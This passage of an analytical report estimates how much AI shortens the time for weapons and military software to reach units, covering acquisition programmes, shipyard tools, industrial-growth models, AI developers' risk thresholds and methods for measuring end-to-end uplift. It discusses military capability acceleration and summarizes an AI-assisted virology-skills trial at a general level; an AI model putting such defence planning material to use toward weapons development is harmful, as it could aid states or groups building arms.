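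The Space Force accepted the main part of the system from the contractor, Raytheon, in July 2025, after officials waived some requirements. GAO reports that testers then tried previously untested functions, such as moving satellites in orbit, and found more faults. One affected the correction of the satellites' clocks. GPS works by timing signals that travel about 300 metres in a millionth of a second, so small clock errors become large errors in position. The system could not take control of the satellites until engineers fixed the clock fault.

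Late in 2025 the Air Force's acquisition chief recommended cancelling OCX, and the Pentagon did so in April 2026, after 16 years. Meanwhile, engineers had kept the old control system going with small upgrades that let it operate newer satellites and use their encrypted military signal, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Cancels $6B GPS Ground System Contract*. The old system still needs the other functions planned for OCX, so it is not yet clear whether small upgrades can replace OCX completely.

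OCX programmers reported using DevSecOps, which combines coding, security checks and release in one continuous cycle. But the programme had a fixed list of requirements and did not aim for an early version with only the most useful functions, so DevSecOps brought few of the benefits that Kessel Run got from giving its users a small tool.

### Why some code reaches users and some does not

Much of the F-35's delay came from hardware. Most of the Aegis fixes ran on computers that ships already carried, while the new F-35 software needed a processor whose design was still changing. Programmers could not finish stabilising the code while the processor was incomplete, and aircraft fitted with the new processor could not simply go back to the old code.

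Every change also requires *regression testing*, which means repeating old tests to check that the change has not broken anything that already worked. If any two of Block 4's original 66 capabilities could interfere with each other, testers would have 2,145 pairs to consider. Adding a dozen capabilities, an 18 percent increase, would raise the number of pairs by 40 percent, to 3,003. Most pairs never interact, and engineers can design software to keep parts separate, but someone still has to identify the pairs that could interfere.

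Connections to other systems are harder to test. Schmidt and Guertin (2026), in *The Pentagon's Revolution in Software-Defined Warfare and Its Testing Dilemma*, argue that the Pentagon can now field software faster than it can test it. Both have headed DOT&E, so they have reason to value its work. But they give a specific example from Project Overmatch, the Navy's effort to connect its forces through shared networks. The Navy fielded one capability quickly by sending it out over the air, but checking that it worked with everything else at scale was complicated and slow.

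Security approval can delay code that has passed its other tests, because an official who reviews each version as if it were new may take longer than the programmers took to write it. Kessel Run used a continuous authorisation, under which officials approve and monitor the process that produces the software, so routine updates don't each need a full review. This depends on frequent security testing, which many weapons programmes do late. GAO found that only four of 19 middle-tier programmes had completed or planned the recommended cybersecurity assessments before moving to another acquisition route. The B-52 bomber's new radar will go through two of its main security tests after production starts, when faults are harder to fix.

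### The software acquisition pathway

In 2020 the Pentagon created a separate route for buying software, called the software acquisition pathway. Programmes that use it are meant to deliver working software to users within a year of the first funding and update it at least once a year after that. In March 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made it the preferred route for all software development in weapons programmes.

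GAO's 2026 audit found three of the most expensive programmes on the pathway, up from none a year earlier. One is an additional software effort for the XM30 fighting vehicle. The other two, a ground system for missile-warning satellites and a new generation of military GPS receivers, moved to the pathway after their five years on the middle tier ran out, so it could not have shortened their early work.

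Another 48 programmes said they used modern software methods on other routes. GAO doubts they get the full benefit, because the requirements process on those routes generally fixes in advance what the software must do. Fewer than half of the programmes using modern methods had a *software factory*, a shared set of tools that lets developers and users work together daily.

The count is low partly because GAO reviews expensive weapons that consist mostly of hardware. The count may also miss some use of the pathway. The F-22 fighter's managers told GAO that they had moved all of the aircraft's software modernisation to the pathway in October 2025. They expect to set priorities across projects that used to run separately.

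### How much of a coding gain reaches the ship

The Aegis loop can be used to estimate what AI coding tools would add. The table uses McLane's times for getting and analysing the data. The other times are assumptions: five days to write a change, 25 days to test and approve it, or five with automated tests, and two days to send it and brief the crew.

| Stage of the Navy's progress | Data | Writing | Testing and approval | Sending and briefing | Total | Total if writing is ten times faster |
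|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the fighting | 40 days | 5 | 25 | 2 | 72 days | 67.5 days (1.07 times faster) |
| Data in two days | 2 days | 5 | 25 | 2 | 34 days | 29.5 days (1.15 times faster) |
| Automated tests as well | 2 days | 5 | 5 | 2 | 14 days | 9.5 days (1.47 times faster) |

The same coding tool helps a force far more once it has shortened the other steps in delivering a fix. At the start of the fighting, better data links would have saved 38 days and AI coding less than five. A service that gives programmers AI tools but keeps slow data links and manual tests will probably not get fixes to its ships much sooner.

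The gain is harder to estimate for a programme like OCX. AI might have helped engineers correct faults sooner once testers found them, but many of the faults became known only after the Space Force had accepted the system. Testing the faulty functions earlier would probably have saved more time than writing the code faster.

If AI shortens the whole path from need to use, the effect should still appear in software updates before it appears in missiles or ships. A single file can go to every ship with a compatible version, so production takes almost no time, and crews often need only a short briefing. Updates are also frequent enough to measure changes in speed, since a combat system may go through dozens in a year, whereas a missile programme produces one fielding date in a decade.

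The Navy may already have the data to test whether AI speeds up software updates. In Breaking Defense's *Updating Navy warships at the speed of software*, two Navy Department officials, James Day and Justin Fanelli, wrote that programmes now report how long they take to deliver and certify an update. The most useful measure would be the time from a crew reporting a fault to the ship using the fix, counting updates that the Navy later withdrew. If that time does not fall as programmers adopt AI tools, there will be little reason to expect AI to bring missiles into service much sooner.

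## Judging whether AI shortens the later stages

Unlike software updates, missiles, aircraft and ships need test ranges, factories and contracts. The bottleneck calculations assumed that AI leaves the stages that depend on them as slow as before. If that is wrong, the results change a great deal. In the 132-month example, making the other stages 1.5 times faster saved as much time as eliminating design.

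The evidence that AI speeds up the later stages varies in quality. Some gains have been measured in studies that timed the same work with and without AI and published the data. Others are only claimed by an organisation that makes or uses the tool. The rest are projected but not yet observed. Most gains reported so far are claims about single tasks.

### Testing

Engineers have to write test plans, hazard analyses and cost estimates before an aircraft makes a test flight. The US Air Force's AI Flight Test Assistant now writes first drafts of these documents. *From weeks to minutes*, an Air Force article by Cloys, gives two examples. Someone in the 96th Test Wing spent less than ten minutes setting up the tool to draft rough cost estimates. Each draft used to take several people hours and now takes under a minute. An operational tester got a first draft of the measures for a test in less than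 two hours, instead of more than 20.

Both gains are claims by the tool's owner. The comparison with 20 hours probably overstates the time saved, because an engineer also used those hours to think about what to measure. Someone still has to review and correct the AI's draft.

Writing test documents faster shortens a test campaign only if the testing is waiting on them. Formal testing of the ATACMS missile took 15 months, or about 65 weeks. Suppose the paperwork beforehand took another ten weeks, half for drafting and half for reviews and signatures. Drafting ten times faster would cut the 75-week total by 4.5 weeks, or 6 percent. If mechanics needed the same ten weeks to prepare the missile, faster drafting would save no time.

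AI drafting might help more at the end of a test, because Air Force programmes have usually had to wait for a signed final report before seeing any findings. A tool that drafts the report in a day would shorten that wait, provided the responsible official signs it soon afterwards.

Larger savings would require fewer flights. Showing 90 percent reliability with 80 percent confidence takes 16 successful shots in a row. If engineers could justify counting a simulation as eight of those shots, they would need to fire only eight missiles, which would save eight months at one shot a month. But they can justify that only by checking the simulation against earlier flights, and the T-7A's models would have failed such a check at steep angles. Ender's Foundry, one of the Pentagon's seven AI projects, aims to speed up simulation and link it more closely to development, according to the Department of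 War, but any saving in flights is still a projection.

### Shipyards and factories

The most prominent claims about production concern Ship OS, software that the US Navy is buying from the data-analysis company Palantir for $448 million. It combines records from shipyards and suppliers to show which jobs and parts are delaying work. According to the Navy's *Navy Invests $448 Million in AI and Autonomy to Accelerate Shipbuilding* (2025), a pilot at the submarine builder Electric Boat cut schedule planning from 160 hours of manual work to under ten minutes, and material reviews at Portsmouth Naval Shipyard went from weeks to under an hour.

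Planning itself takes up very little of the labor in submarine construction. American yards spent nearly 29 million hours building submarines in 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *Navy Says Submarine Maintenance Delays Fell Over 40% in FY26* (2026). Even if planners redid the 160-hour schedule every week, they would spend about 8,300 hours a year, or 0.03 percent of that total.

If planners can rebuild a schedule in ten minutes, they can do it every morning and move welders to other jobs when a part is late. If better schedules saved 5 percent of construction hours, they would free 1.45 million hours a year, over 170 times the hours the planners save. The Navy has not published evidence of such savings.

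It would also leave two main causes of delay largely in place. GAO's *Navy Readiness* (2026) attributes slow construction of Virginia-class submarines to late material and a shortage of experienced workers. The two boats delivered in 2025 were each more than three years late.

Palantir's contract addresses the late material. The company's payments depend heavily on results, such as cutting the delivery time of one valve from 12 months to ten, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy, Palantir unveil ShipOS in a bid to boost nuclear sub production* (2025). If that valve alone were holding up a boat, the boat would arrive two months sooner, which is about a twentieth of a three-year delay. The software would have to do the same for many parts to remove the whole delay.

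The contract lasts two years, and the goal is to reach 100 suppliers. After that, the companies are supposed to pay for the software themselves. Their decisions will be better evidence than the pilots, because a shipyard is unlikely to spend its own money on a tool that saves only planning hours.

Some early figures on outcomes come from submarine repair, where a Navy admiral said that maintenance delays had fallen from about 1,400 days in fiscal year 2025 to 780 in fiscal year 2026, though another outlet reported different yearly figures from the same speech. He credited much of the improvement to earlier purchases of spare parts. Defense News' *US Navy hopes new funding model can cut sub maintenance delays* (2022) described the Navy's plan to have 90 to 95 percent of the material on hand when a repair period starts, up from 40 to 50 percent. The Navy announced Ship OS only in December 2025,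 so it can explain little of the change. It may have helped at Portsmouth, where the admiral said repairs were on schedule.

#### Automated plants

Factories can already run with very few people. The Japanese company FANUC has run a plant since 2001 where robots assemble other robots around the clock, according to IMD's *Beyond chatbots* (2025). People still do most of the welding on submarines, largely because yards build so few. If programming a robot for one job takes 1,000 hours, that is 36 seconds per car over 100,000 cars, but 100 hours per boat over ten submarines. AI that lets a robot see and correct its own work could remove much of that programming, which would make automation worthwhile for small production runs.

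Anduril, a defence technology company, is betting on something close to this with a "software-defined shipyard" in Maryland. Shephard Media's *Anduril’s $6.6bn wager on fixing America’s submarine bottleneck* reports that the company has committed $3.7 billion of private money, and that the Navy has added up to $2.9 billion, which it will pay as the yard shows results. The yard's output is a projection until the company has built and staffed it.

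3D printing can replace some slow steps, such as waiting for a casting. The metal shell of Aires Tide took less than six days to print. Workers usually still have to heat-treat, machine and inspect a printed part, and a missile also needs a motor, a seeker and a warhead.

### Contracts and Open Arsenal

The Pentagon gives its three million military and civilian staff access to commercial AI models through a service called GenAI.mil. Contracting officers can use it to draft requests for bids and to compare offers. There is little public evidence that they sign contracts sooner as a result.

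Using AI to draft contracts faster would shorten a missile order only slightly. CSIS expects the next JASSM contract to take six months to sign, with the first missile arriving 36 months later. If drafting takes two of those six months and AI nearly eliminates that time, the total wait falls from 42 months to about 40. Saving two months would matter much more for software or simple drones, where the contract can take longer than the work.

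The law also sets some minimum times. Companies generally have at least 30 days to answer a large competitive request for bids. If a losing bidder protests, GAO has up to 100 days to rule, and work on the contract usually stops in the meantime. An AI model cannot shorten these periods, though better-written requests might lead to fewer protests.

The strategy says Open Arsenal will speed up the "TechINT-to-capability development pipeline", turning intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". TechINT is technical intelligence from sources such as intercepted signals and captured equipment. Hours may be enough to add an entry to a jammer's library once analysts have recorded the enemy's signal, if that counts as a weapon. Hours are hardly credible for physical weapons. Even the GBU-28 bomb, which reused existing parts, took about a month.

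The January strategy's first goal for Open Arsenal was a demonstration with its future users, due by 9 July 2026. A demonstration is far short of fielding a weapon, and Kane and Chaudhry reported that the Pentagon had not commented on the project's status by mid-August. CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office, describes the project's aim in nearly the same words as the strategy. Secret results may exist, but the claim that intelligence can become weapons in hours is still a projection.

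### The case that every stage speeds up

None of these tools comes close to removing the later stages as a limit. People who expect very rapid fielding mostly have far more capable AI in mind. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, describes the general idea in AI Prospects' *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation*. He expects AI to expand *general implementation capacity*, the speed and scale at which people can design complicated systems, put them into use and keep changing them. That would include robotics and manufacturing, as well as the planning and negotiation that slow governments.

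If Drexler is right, no slow stage would remain to limit the gain from faster design. He thinks armed forces could change their equipment and where it is deployed within years rather than decades, perhaps within months. But his essay argues for preparing plans and gives no data on how long any stage would take. He also points out that the change may not start soon, even if it is fast once it does.

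Drexler also says that capacity of this kind solves problems on the condition that it is "given coherent objectives", which he admits are hard to come by. The Navy, for example, wanted its Constellation frigate to have more capability and less weight. AI could have shown officials the trade-off sooner, but they would still have had to choose which to put first.

#### Robots that build robot factories

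In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought describe three phases of industrial growth. In the first, AI directs human workers, which could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. In the second, robots replace the workers, and robot factories can copy themselves about once a year. In the third, machines that build with individual atoms could copy themselves in days or weeks. Davidson and MacAskill later discussed the case for an economy that doubles every week, and the limits natural resources would set, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*

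The last phase depends on technology that nobody has built. The yearly doubling has better support, because Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, derived a similar figure from American industrial statistics. Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, used 2017 tables of what 402 industries buy from one another and what equipment they hold. He treated robots and computer chips as ordinary industrial products and assumed they could do all the work people now do. He then calculated how fast the whole system could grow if it reinvested everything it made.

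If factories worth $100 billion could make $100 billion of new factories and robots each year, after replacing whatever wore out, their value would double in the first year. Today people consume about four-fifths of what the economy makes, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. More factories would be of little use now because nobody would be available to work in them.

In Binder's model, the economy doubles about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time. If it reinvested only half its output, it would double every 20 months. Making robots and chips ten times as expensive would not change the rate much. Binder holds technology at its 2017 level, so the growth comes only from making more of the same machines.

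The transition would be slower, because today's economy makes few robots and few of the machine tools needed to build them. Binder expects the first doubling of total output to take several years. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two.

Such growth would mostly shorten the time needed to build weapons in large numbers. A factory that makes 600 missiles a year takes 40 months to make 2,000 and 400 months to make 20,000. If its output doubled every year, it would reach 2,000 after about 21 months and 20,000 after about 55. The first missile of a new type would not necessarily arrive sooner, because adding factories does not shorten a series of steps that must be done in order.

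#### Whether the assumptions hold

The calculation depends on AI that can do any cognitive job at a competitive cost and also control a robot. Binder says current systems are not close to this and that he has failed to automate his own job. In an essay for the Modern War Institute, Lavelle notes that general-purpose robots are still clumsy at many of the tasks needed to build military hardware. Binder replies that robot hands are already good enough for much of this work but need better AI control.

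The weak-link argument also applies, but two estimates based on the same assumption differ widely. Charles Jones and Tonetti's model implied that infinite productivity in 95 percent of tasks raises output by a factor of only about 3.6. Binder says that if people must still do one task in 20, output can grow 20-fold before the economy runs out of workers. The figures differ mainly because the weak-link formula holds the amount of work on the remaining tasks fixed, while Binder assumes everyone else moves into them.

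Workers can move only if they can learn the remaining task. A warehouse worker can probably learn to guide a robot in a few weeks, but learning to inspect submarine reactor welds takes years. Binder's larger figure therefore seems reasonable for a whole economy over a decade, but the smaller one is a better guide to a single weapons programme over three years.

The statistical tables are also limited because they record how much machining an aircraft engine needs, but not how to grow a turbine blade as a single crystal. Robots that copied existing factories would need the same tacit knowledge as the people they replaced. The US government lost this kind of knowledge about making Fogbank.

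### How short the physical steps could be

Some steps take time however well they are planned, because they depend on chemistry, construction or practice. The table gives rough minimum times for a new missile if AI cut the time for design, paperwork and decisions to zero. These times are assumptions and are probably optimistic.

| Step | Assumed time |
|---|---|
| Build the first test missiles, including curing and inspecting the propellant | 2 months |
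| Run three test-and-fix rounds, each with new parts and a flight | 4.5 months |
| Build and equip a plant | 18 months |
| Make the first production missiles and hold the operational test | 3 months |
| Train the first unit | 2 months |
| Total | 29.5 months |

The reliability flights, mould tests and salt fog tests happen while builders work on the plant. The total time is about 4.5 times shorter than GAO's 132-month average. If an existing plant could make the missile, the total would be 11.5 months, more than 11 times shorter than the average. The Navy fielded Polaris in a little under four years without AI, so the estimate that includes plant construction is not absurd.

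On these assumptions, unavoidable physical steps would take less than a quarter of the time major programmes take now. This is the optimists' best argument, because most of the rest goes on staffing, funding, getting parts and making decisions, and AI might help with each of them. It also means governments decide how much of that time they save. Drexler's scenario depends on urgency overcoming institutional habits, as it did for Polaris.

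Plant construction accounts for most of the total, and large facilities take far longer than 18 months. GAO's *Naval Shipyards* describes a 50-year programme to rebuild the Navy's four repair yards. Ships are also slow to build. The aircraft carrier *Enterprise* has slipped from July 2030 to March 2031. In its budget documents, the Navy attributes the delay to construction work that had to come before launch, according to Defense Daily's *HII Working Through Carrier And LHA Amphib Delays*.

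Skilled labour is a less rigid limit than curing or construction. HII, which builds the Navy's carriers, hired more than 6,000 shipbuilders in the first ten months of 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *HII books $32.4 billion in new contracts in one quarter* (2026). Some hiring only moves workers between yards. A yard building Coast Guard ships told GAO that it lost several workers in two weeks after a nearby yard raised wages. A shipyard apprenticeship commonly takes about four years, but AI could shorten it considerably if it could watch through a camera and guide a beginner through a difficult weld, as in Davidson and Hadshar's first phase. This would probably be the most useful thing AI could do for shipyards before robots can weld submarines, but it still needs a trial with real apprentices.

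### Designing around the slow stages

Engineers can also avoid a slow stage by designing a weapon that hardly needs it. The F-35 program planned to test each version of the aircraft for 16,000 hours, twice its design life. By the same rule, a drone designed to last 200 hours would need only 400 hours of testing. Engineers can similarly avoid slow stages by using existing rocket motors or building ships to commercial standards.

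Lavelle recommends buying large numbers of cheap weapons with short lives. A missile stockpile illustrates his reasoning. A force that wants 2,000 missiles has to buy 100 a year if each lasts 20 years, but 400 a year if each lasts five. After firing 1,000 in a war, it could replace them in two and a half years with the larger production line, instead of ten with the smaller one. The five-year missile would have to cost about a quarter as much to keep the annual bill the same, though the force would also spend less on maintenance.

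The loss in performance can be worth accepting. Suppose a complex missile arrives after 132 months, destroys its target 80 percent of the time, and factories can make 600 a year. A simple missile arrives after 36 months, destroys its target 20 percent of the time, and factories can make 2,500 a year. To destroy 500 targets, the force needs 625 complex missiles or 2,500 simple ones. Ignoring the time each production line needs to reach full speed, the force would have enough simple missiles after 48 months and enough complex ones after about 145 months, about eight years later.

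The calculation does not hold if the simple missile's warhead is too small to damage a bridge or a bunker, or if the missile cannot fly far enough. Buying more missiles does not help in those cases, as Watling found with some Ukrainian munitions. Four times as many missiles also need more launchers, storage and crews, and more ships to carry them to a distant war.

According to Mondaq's *Navy Shipbuilding Plan Signals Industrial Shift* (2026), the Navy's May 2026 shipbuilding plan also combines expensive ships with simpler and uncrewed ones, and would raise the share of construction work done outside the main yards from about 10 percent to as much as 50 percent. The Navy wants smaller yards to build modules, which would bring in workers the main yards cannot hire.

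Builders typically deliver large commercial ships about four years after the contract, GAO found, while the Navy commonly needs more than a decade for a new ship. Much of that gap comes from the Navy starting construction before it has finished the design. Some comes from radars, weapons and protection against damage, which cargo ships lack. A warship built like a cargo ship would arrive sooner but would be more likely to sink after a hit.

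Simplifying a weapon does not require AI. Iran designed the Shahed-136 before today's AI design tools existed, and the American LUCAS drone followed the same approach. AI could improve performance within the limits of an existing factory, because it can search through far more designs that use only available motors, steel and machines. If it raised the simple missile's success rate from 20 to 25 percent, the force would need 2,000 missiles instead of 2,500, shortening production by more than two months. But engineers would have to give the model accurate data on what each supplier can make, and companies often keep such data private.

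## Measuring how much AI shortens the time to service

Adding up the time AI saves on individual tasks does not show whether a weapon reaches its users sooner. An evaluator reporting end-to-end uplift, perhaps for an AI company or a defence ministry, needs to define it precisely and then estimate it for a particular weapon. Little such work has been published on weapons, so the most useful lessons about method come from studies of software, laboratory biology and AI research.

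### The measure

End-to-end uplift is a ratio of two times:

U = T₀ / T₁

T₀ is the time from a stated event, such as a commander's request, until trained units hold a stated number of the weapon, if nobody on the project uses AI. T₁ is the time between the same two events if people on the project use AI. The number of weapons matters because time saved in design is a smaller share of the total when a factory has to make thousands of copies.

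Reporting the time saved alongside the uplift ratio is helpful. An uplift of 1.1 on a 132-month missile programme saves 12 months, while 1.4 on a six-week radio change saves 12 days.

A ratio of average times, like cycle-time statistics, leaves out cancelled projects. An evaluator can instead compare the share of projects in a group that have delivered by each date, with and without AI.

### Why counting output misleads

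Counting what engineers produce is easier than timing a whole project, and the two measures can give very different answers. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one in the same calendar week a year earlier.

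The full set of tools, including autonomous agents, raised commits (saved batches of changes) by 180 percent, the number of projects developers worked on by 50 percent, and releases by only 30 percent. Lines of code are an even worse measure of finished software than commits. Agents that work alongside the developer raised lines of code by 741 percent and releases by 20 percent, so a vendor could advertise an 8.4-fold gain when releases had grown only 1.2-fold.

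Release counts also don't measure use. The number of new apps rose across the large app marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not. Demirer and colleagues could not tell whether the extra apps were poor or users were slow to find them. The same gap between delivery and use can occur in a military force, as when some Apache units received Shadow drones but left them at home.

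More output per month doesn't mean each project finishes sooner. In a steady flow of work, the average time a project takes equals the number of projects in progress divided by the number finished per month. If developers have 1.5 times as many projects in progress and finish 1.3 times as many per month, the average project takes about 15 percent longer. This is a rough estimate from the GitHub figures, because one project can have many releases.

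The GitHub results come from software, where production costs almost nothing. The researchers warn that the figures may not apply to other fields, and they did not study software that companies write for internal use, which is probably the closest civilian equivalent of military code.

#### A trial in a real laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the kind of trial a weapons evaluator would want, but in biology. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use leading AI models. Such models had outscored experts on written biology tests.

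In the AI group, 5.2 percent completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6 percent of the internet group. Only nine people finished in all, so the difference could easily be chance. The AI group got further on 21 of 22 monitored steps and grew cells successfully about six days sooner. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

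The AI group requested its first materials sooner than the internet group, but it requested the correct materials at about the same rate. The models often suggested wrong genetic sequences and reagents. An evaluation that stopped at the planning stage would have given the wrong impression. The result may be out of date, because the participants used models from mid-2025 and later ones may help more.

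#### Asking people how much faster they are

Users are poor judges of their own speed. In a 2025 trial by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 real tasks. They took 19 percent longer with AI but believed they had been 20 percent faster, according to *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved*. Today's tools are much better, but users can still misjudge how fast they work.

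### What AI developers measure now

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish frameworks that list the dangerous abilities they check for in new models. Neither framework includes a measure of how much sooner a state could field a weapon.

Version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a threshold for AI that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields that affect international security. The policy lists weapons development as one such field, along with energy, robotics and AI itself. But Anthropic says that "for now, our evaluations will focus specifically on AI R&D", partly because that is easier to assess.

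Anthropic added a threshold to its policy in March 2025 for models that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs" develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, according to its version history (Anthropic, 2026). Version 3.1 refers instead to teams with expert support, and only to chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic revised the policy twice more by the end of May 2026, but the changes it listed did not include a measure for other weapons research.

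OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over a model. It has no category for missiles, drones or other conventional weapons. OpenAI writes that nuclear weapons development "cannot be fully studied outside of a classified context". For biological and chemical threats, its tiers depend on whether a model could help a novice make a known threat or an expert make a new one. These tiers don't measure how long a state would take to equip its units.

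There is a reasonable case for this narrow scope. A few people with a biological weapon could kill a great many, whereas building a cruise missile takes a factory. AI companies also have no range for testing missiles. They do have rules on use, such as Anthropic's policy restricting weapons development, according to Hindustan Times' *What did Anthropic say about abusing Claude AI?*, but these rules don't show how much a model would help someone who got around them.

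#### An outside evaluation of AI research

The closest example for a weapons evaluator to follow is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which tried to measure how much AI was speeding up a whole company's research. METR worked for 11 weeks with access to private data and staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic's models were improving on a benchmark index about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Staff using the best internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive.

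According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered the staff polls very weak evidence because one person's gain does not translate directly into a faster company. METR also warned that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the speedup look larger than it is. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models.

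METR also tentatively estimated that AI accounted for 80 percent of the speedup. If that share applies to the 0.9 gain above a baseline of 1, AI alone would account for a speedup of about 1.7 times. A weapons evaluator must likewise separate AI's effect from that of other changes when a project adopts AI, 3D printing and a simpler contract in the same year.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. A weapons evaluator would probably have to withhold even more, but could follow METR's practice of stating which conclusions depend on withheld evidence.

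*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors it had met its AI research threshold "based on what we expect from future models". A warning about missiles would also have to rest on forecasts, because the actual fielding dates would be known years too late.

### Setting up the estimate

An uplift figure applies only to a particular weapon and a particular state. The evaluator therefore has to record what the state already has, including experienced engineers, test ranges, suppliers, a production line and military units that use a similar weapon.

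Suppose an experienced missile-making state needs 24 months for design and 60 for everything else, while a newcomer needs 72 and 120. If AI makes design four times faster in both, the experienced state saves 18 months, an uplift of 1.27, and the newcomer saves 54 months, an uplift of 1.39. But AI may help the newcomer less, since an inexperienced team may fail to notice a bad suggestion, as happened in the laboratory trial.

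The "without AI" baseline also needs a date. OpenAI compares its models' help to novices with the tools available in 2021. A defence ministry may want that comparison, while a company deciding whether to release a model may want to know what it adds to the models already on sale. If existing models make design four times faster and the new one makes it five times faster, the experienced state's total falls from 66 months to 64.8. The new model's own uplift is then only 1.02, while the uplift from AI as a whole is 1.30.

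### Choosing a method

#### Trials that continue to a physical test

A trial of how much AI helps design teams is fairest if the teams that use it are chosen at random. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, gave an AI assistant to a random share of 4,867 software developers at three companies and found that those who had it completed about 26 percent more tasks. This is good evidence about task completion, but not about time to service.

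For a weapon component, the evaluator should build every design and test it on the same rig, using testers who do not know which teams had AI. Each team's clock stops only when its design passes, so time spent correcting a faulty design counts toward the team's total.

Such trials can detect large gains but not small ones. If the design times of similar teams typically vary by about 40 percent, an evaluator needs about 16 teams in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 1.5-fold speedup at the usual statistical standard, and about 280 in each group to detect a 1.1-fold speedup. Nobody will pay 560 teams to develop missiles, so trials can measure design uplift on components but cannot directly measure end-to-end uplift for a missile.

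#### Matched programmes

The evaluator can instead compare a programme that used AI with an earlier one that was similar in weapon type, technical maturity and contractor experience. This measures the whole time from design to service, but few programmes are similar enough to match, and the best teams may adopt AI first. The result is also available only after the weapon reaches its units. Matching is therefore most useful for software updates and small drones.

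#### Timing each stage

An evaluator can use dated records such as contracts, drawing releases and test reports to time each stage, then add up the times along the critical path. Waiting time should be recorded separately, because a six-month redesign may be one month of work and five months in a queue. This method can give an estimate before the weapon exists. Its main weakness is that stages affect one another. For example, the number of test rounds may fall if the design is better or rise if it was hurried.

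#### Expert forecasts

For stages without good records, the evaluator has to ask experts, preferably range managers and production engineers, since AI specialists may know little about testing or production. Each expert should give a low, likely and high estimate before hearing the others' estimates.

The evaluator can test the experts' accuracy by giving them the early documents of old programmes and asking them to estimate how long each stage took. If their estimates average 20 months for stages that averaged 30, the evaluator can multiply their new estimates by 1.5, though a correction based on a few old programmes is uncertain.

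For a large weapon, stage-by-stage timing is probably the best main method, with trials supplying the design figures and experts filling the gaps.

#### Putting a range on the result

An evaluator has to use the same duration for the later stages in both times in the ratio. If the experienced state's other stages might take anywhere from 60 to 120 months, and AI does not change them, the uplift is between 1.14 and 1.27. An evaluator who instead divided the longest time without AI by the shortest time with it, and the shortest time without AI by the longest time with it, would report a range from 0.67 to 2.18, most of which would be an error caused by the mismatched durations.

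### A scorecard for two weapons

The scorecard below compares a small software change with a complete new weapon. The first case is an anti-jamming update that changes how a drone's radio hops between frequencies. The clock starts when pilots report that a new jammer defeats the radio and stops when 5,000 drones already in units have the update. The second case is a new cruise missile in a state with an experienced manufacturer. The clock starts when the need is stated and stops when trained units hold 1,000 missiles.

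All the drone figures are assumptions, as are all the missile figures with AI. The missile times without AI use the MITRE medians from the earlier calculation, which are 62 months for design and testing together and 38 months from first production to the first unit. The split of the 62 months between design and testing is an assumption. The last production row is based on the assumption that the line builds up over two years to 600 missiles a year.

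The three figures with AI cover a cautious, a central and an optimistic case. In the cautious case, AI only doubles the speed of design. In the central case, design is six times faster and AI also shortens some testing and paperwork. In the optimistic case, design is 12 times faster and every stage speeds up.

| Stage | Drone update without AI (days) | Drone update with AI (days) | Missile without AI (months) | Missile with AI (months) |
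|---|---|---|---|---|
| Establish the need and get approval to start | 4 | 4 / 3 / 2 | 12 | 12 / 11 / 8 |
| Design | 6 | 3 / 1 / 0.5 | 24 | 12 / 4 / 2 |
| Test and fix | 4 | 4 / 3 / 2 | 38 | 38 / 32 / 22 |
| Deliver to the first trained unit | 2 | 2 / 2 / 1.5 | 38 | 38 / 36 / 26 |
| Reach the stated number | 2 | 2 / 2 / 1.5 | 32 | 32 / 32 / 24 |
| Total | 18 | 15 / 11 / 7.5 | 144 | 132 / 115 / 82 |
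| End-to-end uplift | 1 | 1.2 / 1.6 / 2.4 | 1 | 1.1 / 1.3 / 1.8 |

The same speedup in design shortens the drone's timeline by a larger fraction than the missile's, because design takes up a third of the drone's timeline and only a sixth of the missile's. In the central case, drone units get their update a week sooner, while missile units get their thousandth missile 29 months sooner.

Ending the measurement at the missile's first trained unit would raise its central uplift estimate from 1.25 to 1.35. If AI made the missile's design 12 times faster instead of six, with nothing else changed, the uplift would rise only to 1.27. If testing took 22 months instead of 32, it would rise to 1.37. The evaluator should therefore spend more effort finding out whether AI reduces the number of test rounds than measuring the design speedup exactly.

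Anthropic's threshold for AI research is a doubling of the rate of progress. With a similar threshold for weapons, an end-to-end uplift of two, the drone update would qualify only in the optimistic case and the missile would not qualify. But an uplift of 1.8 would still bring the missiles into service about five years sooner, so a threshold based only on the ratio could exclude a change that matters to a rival's planners.

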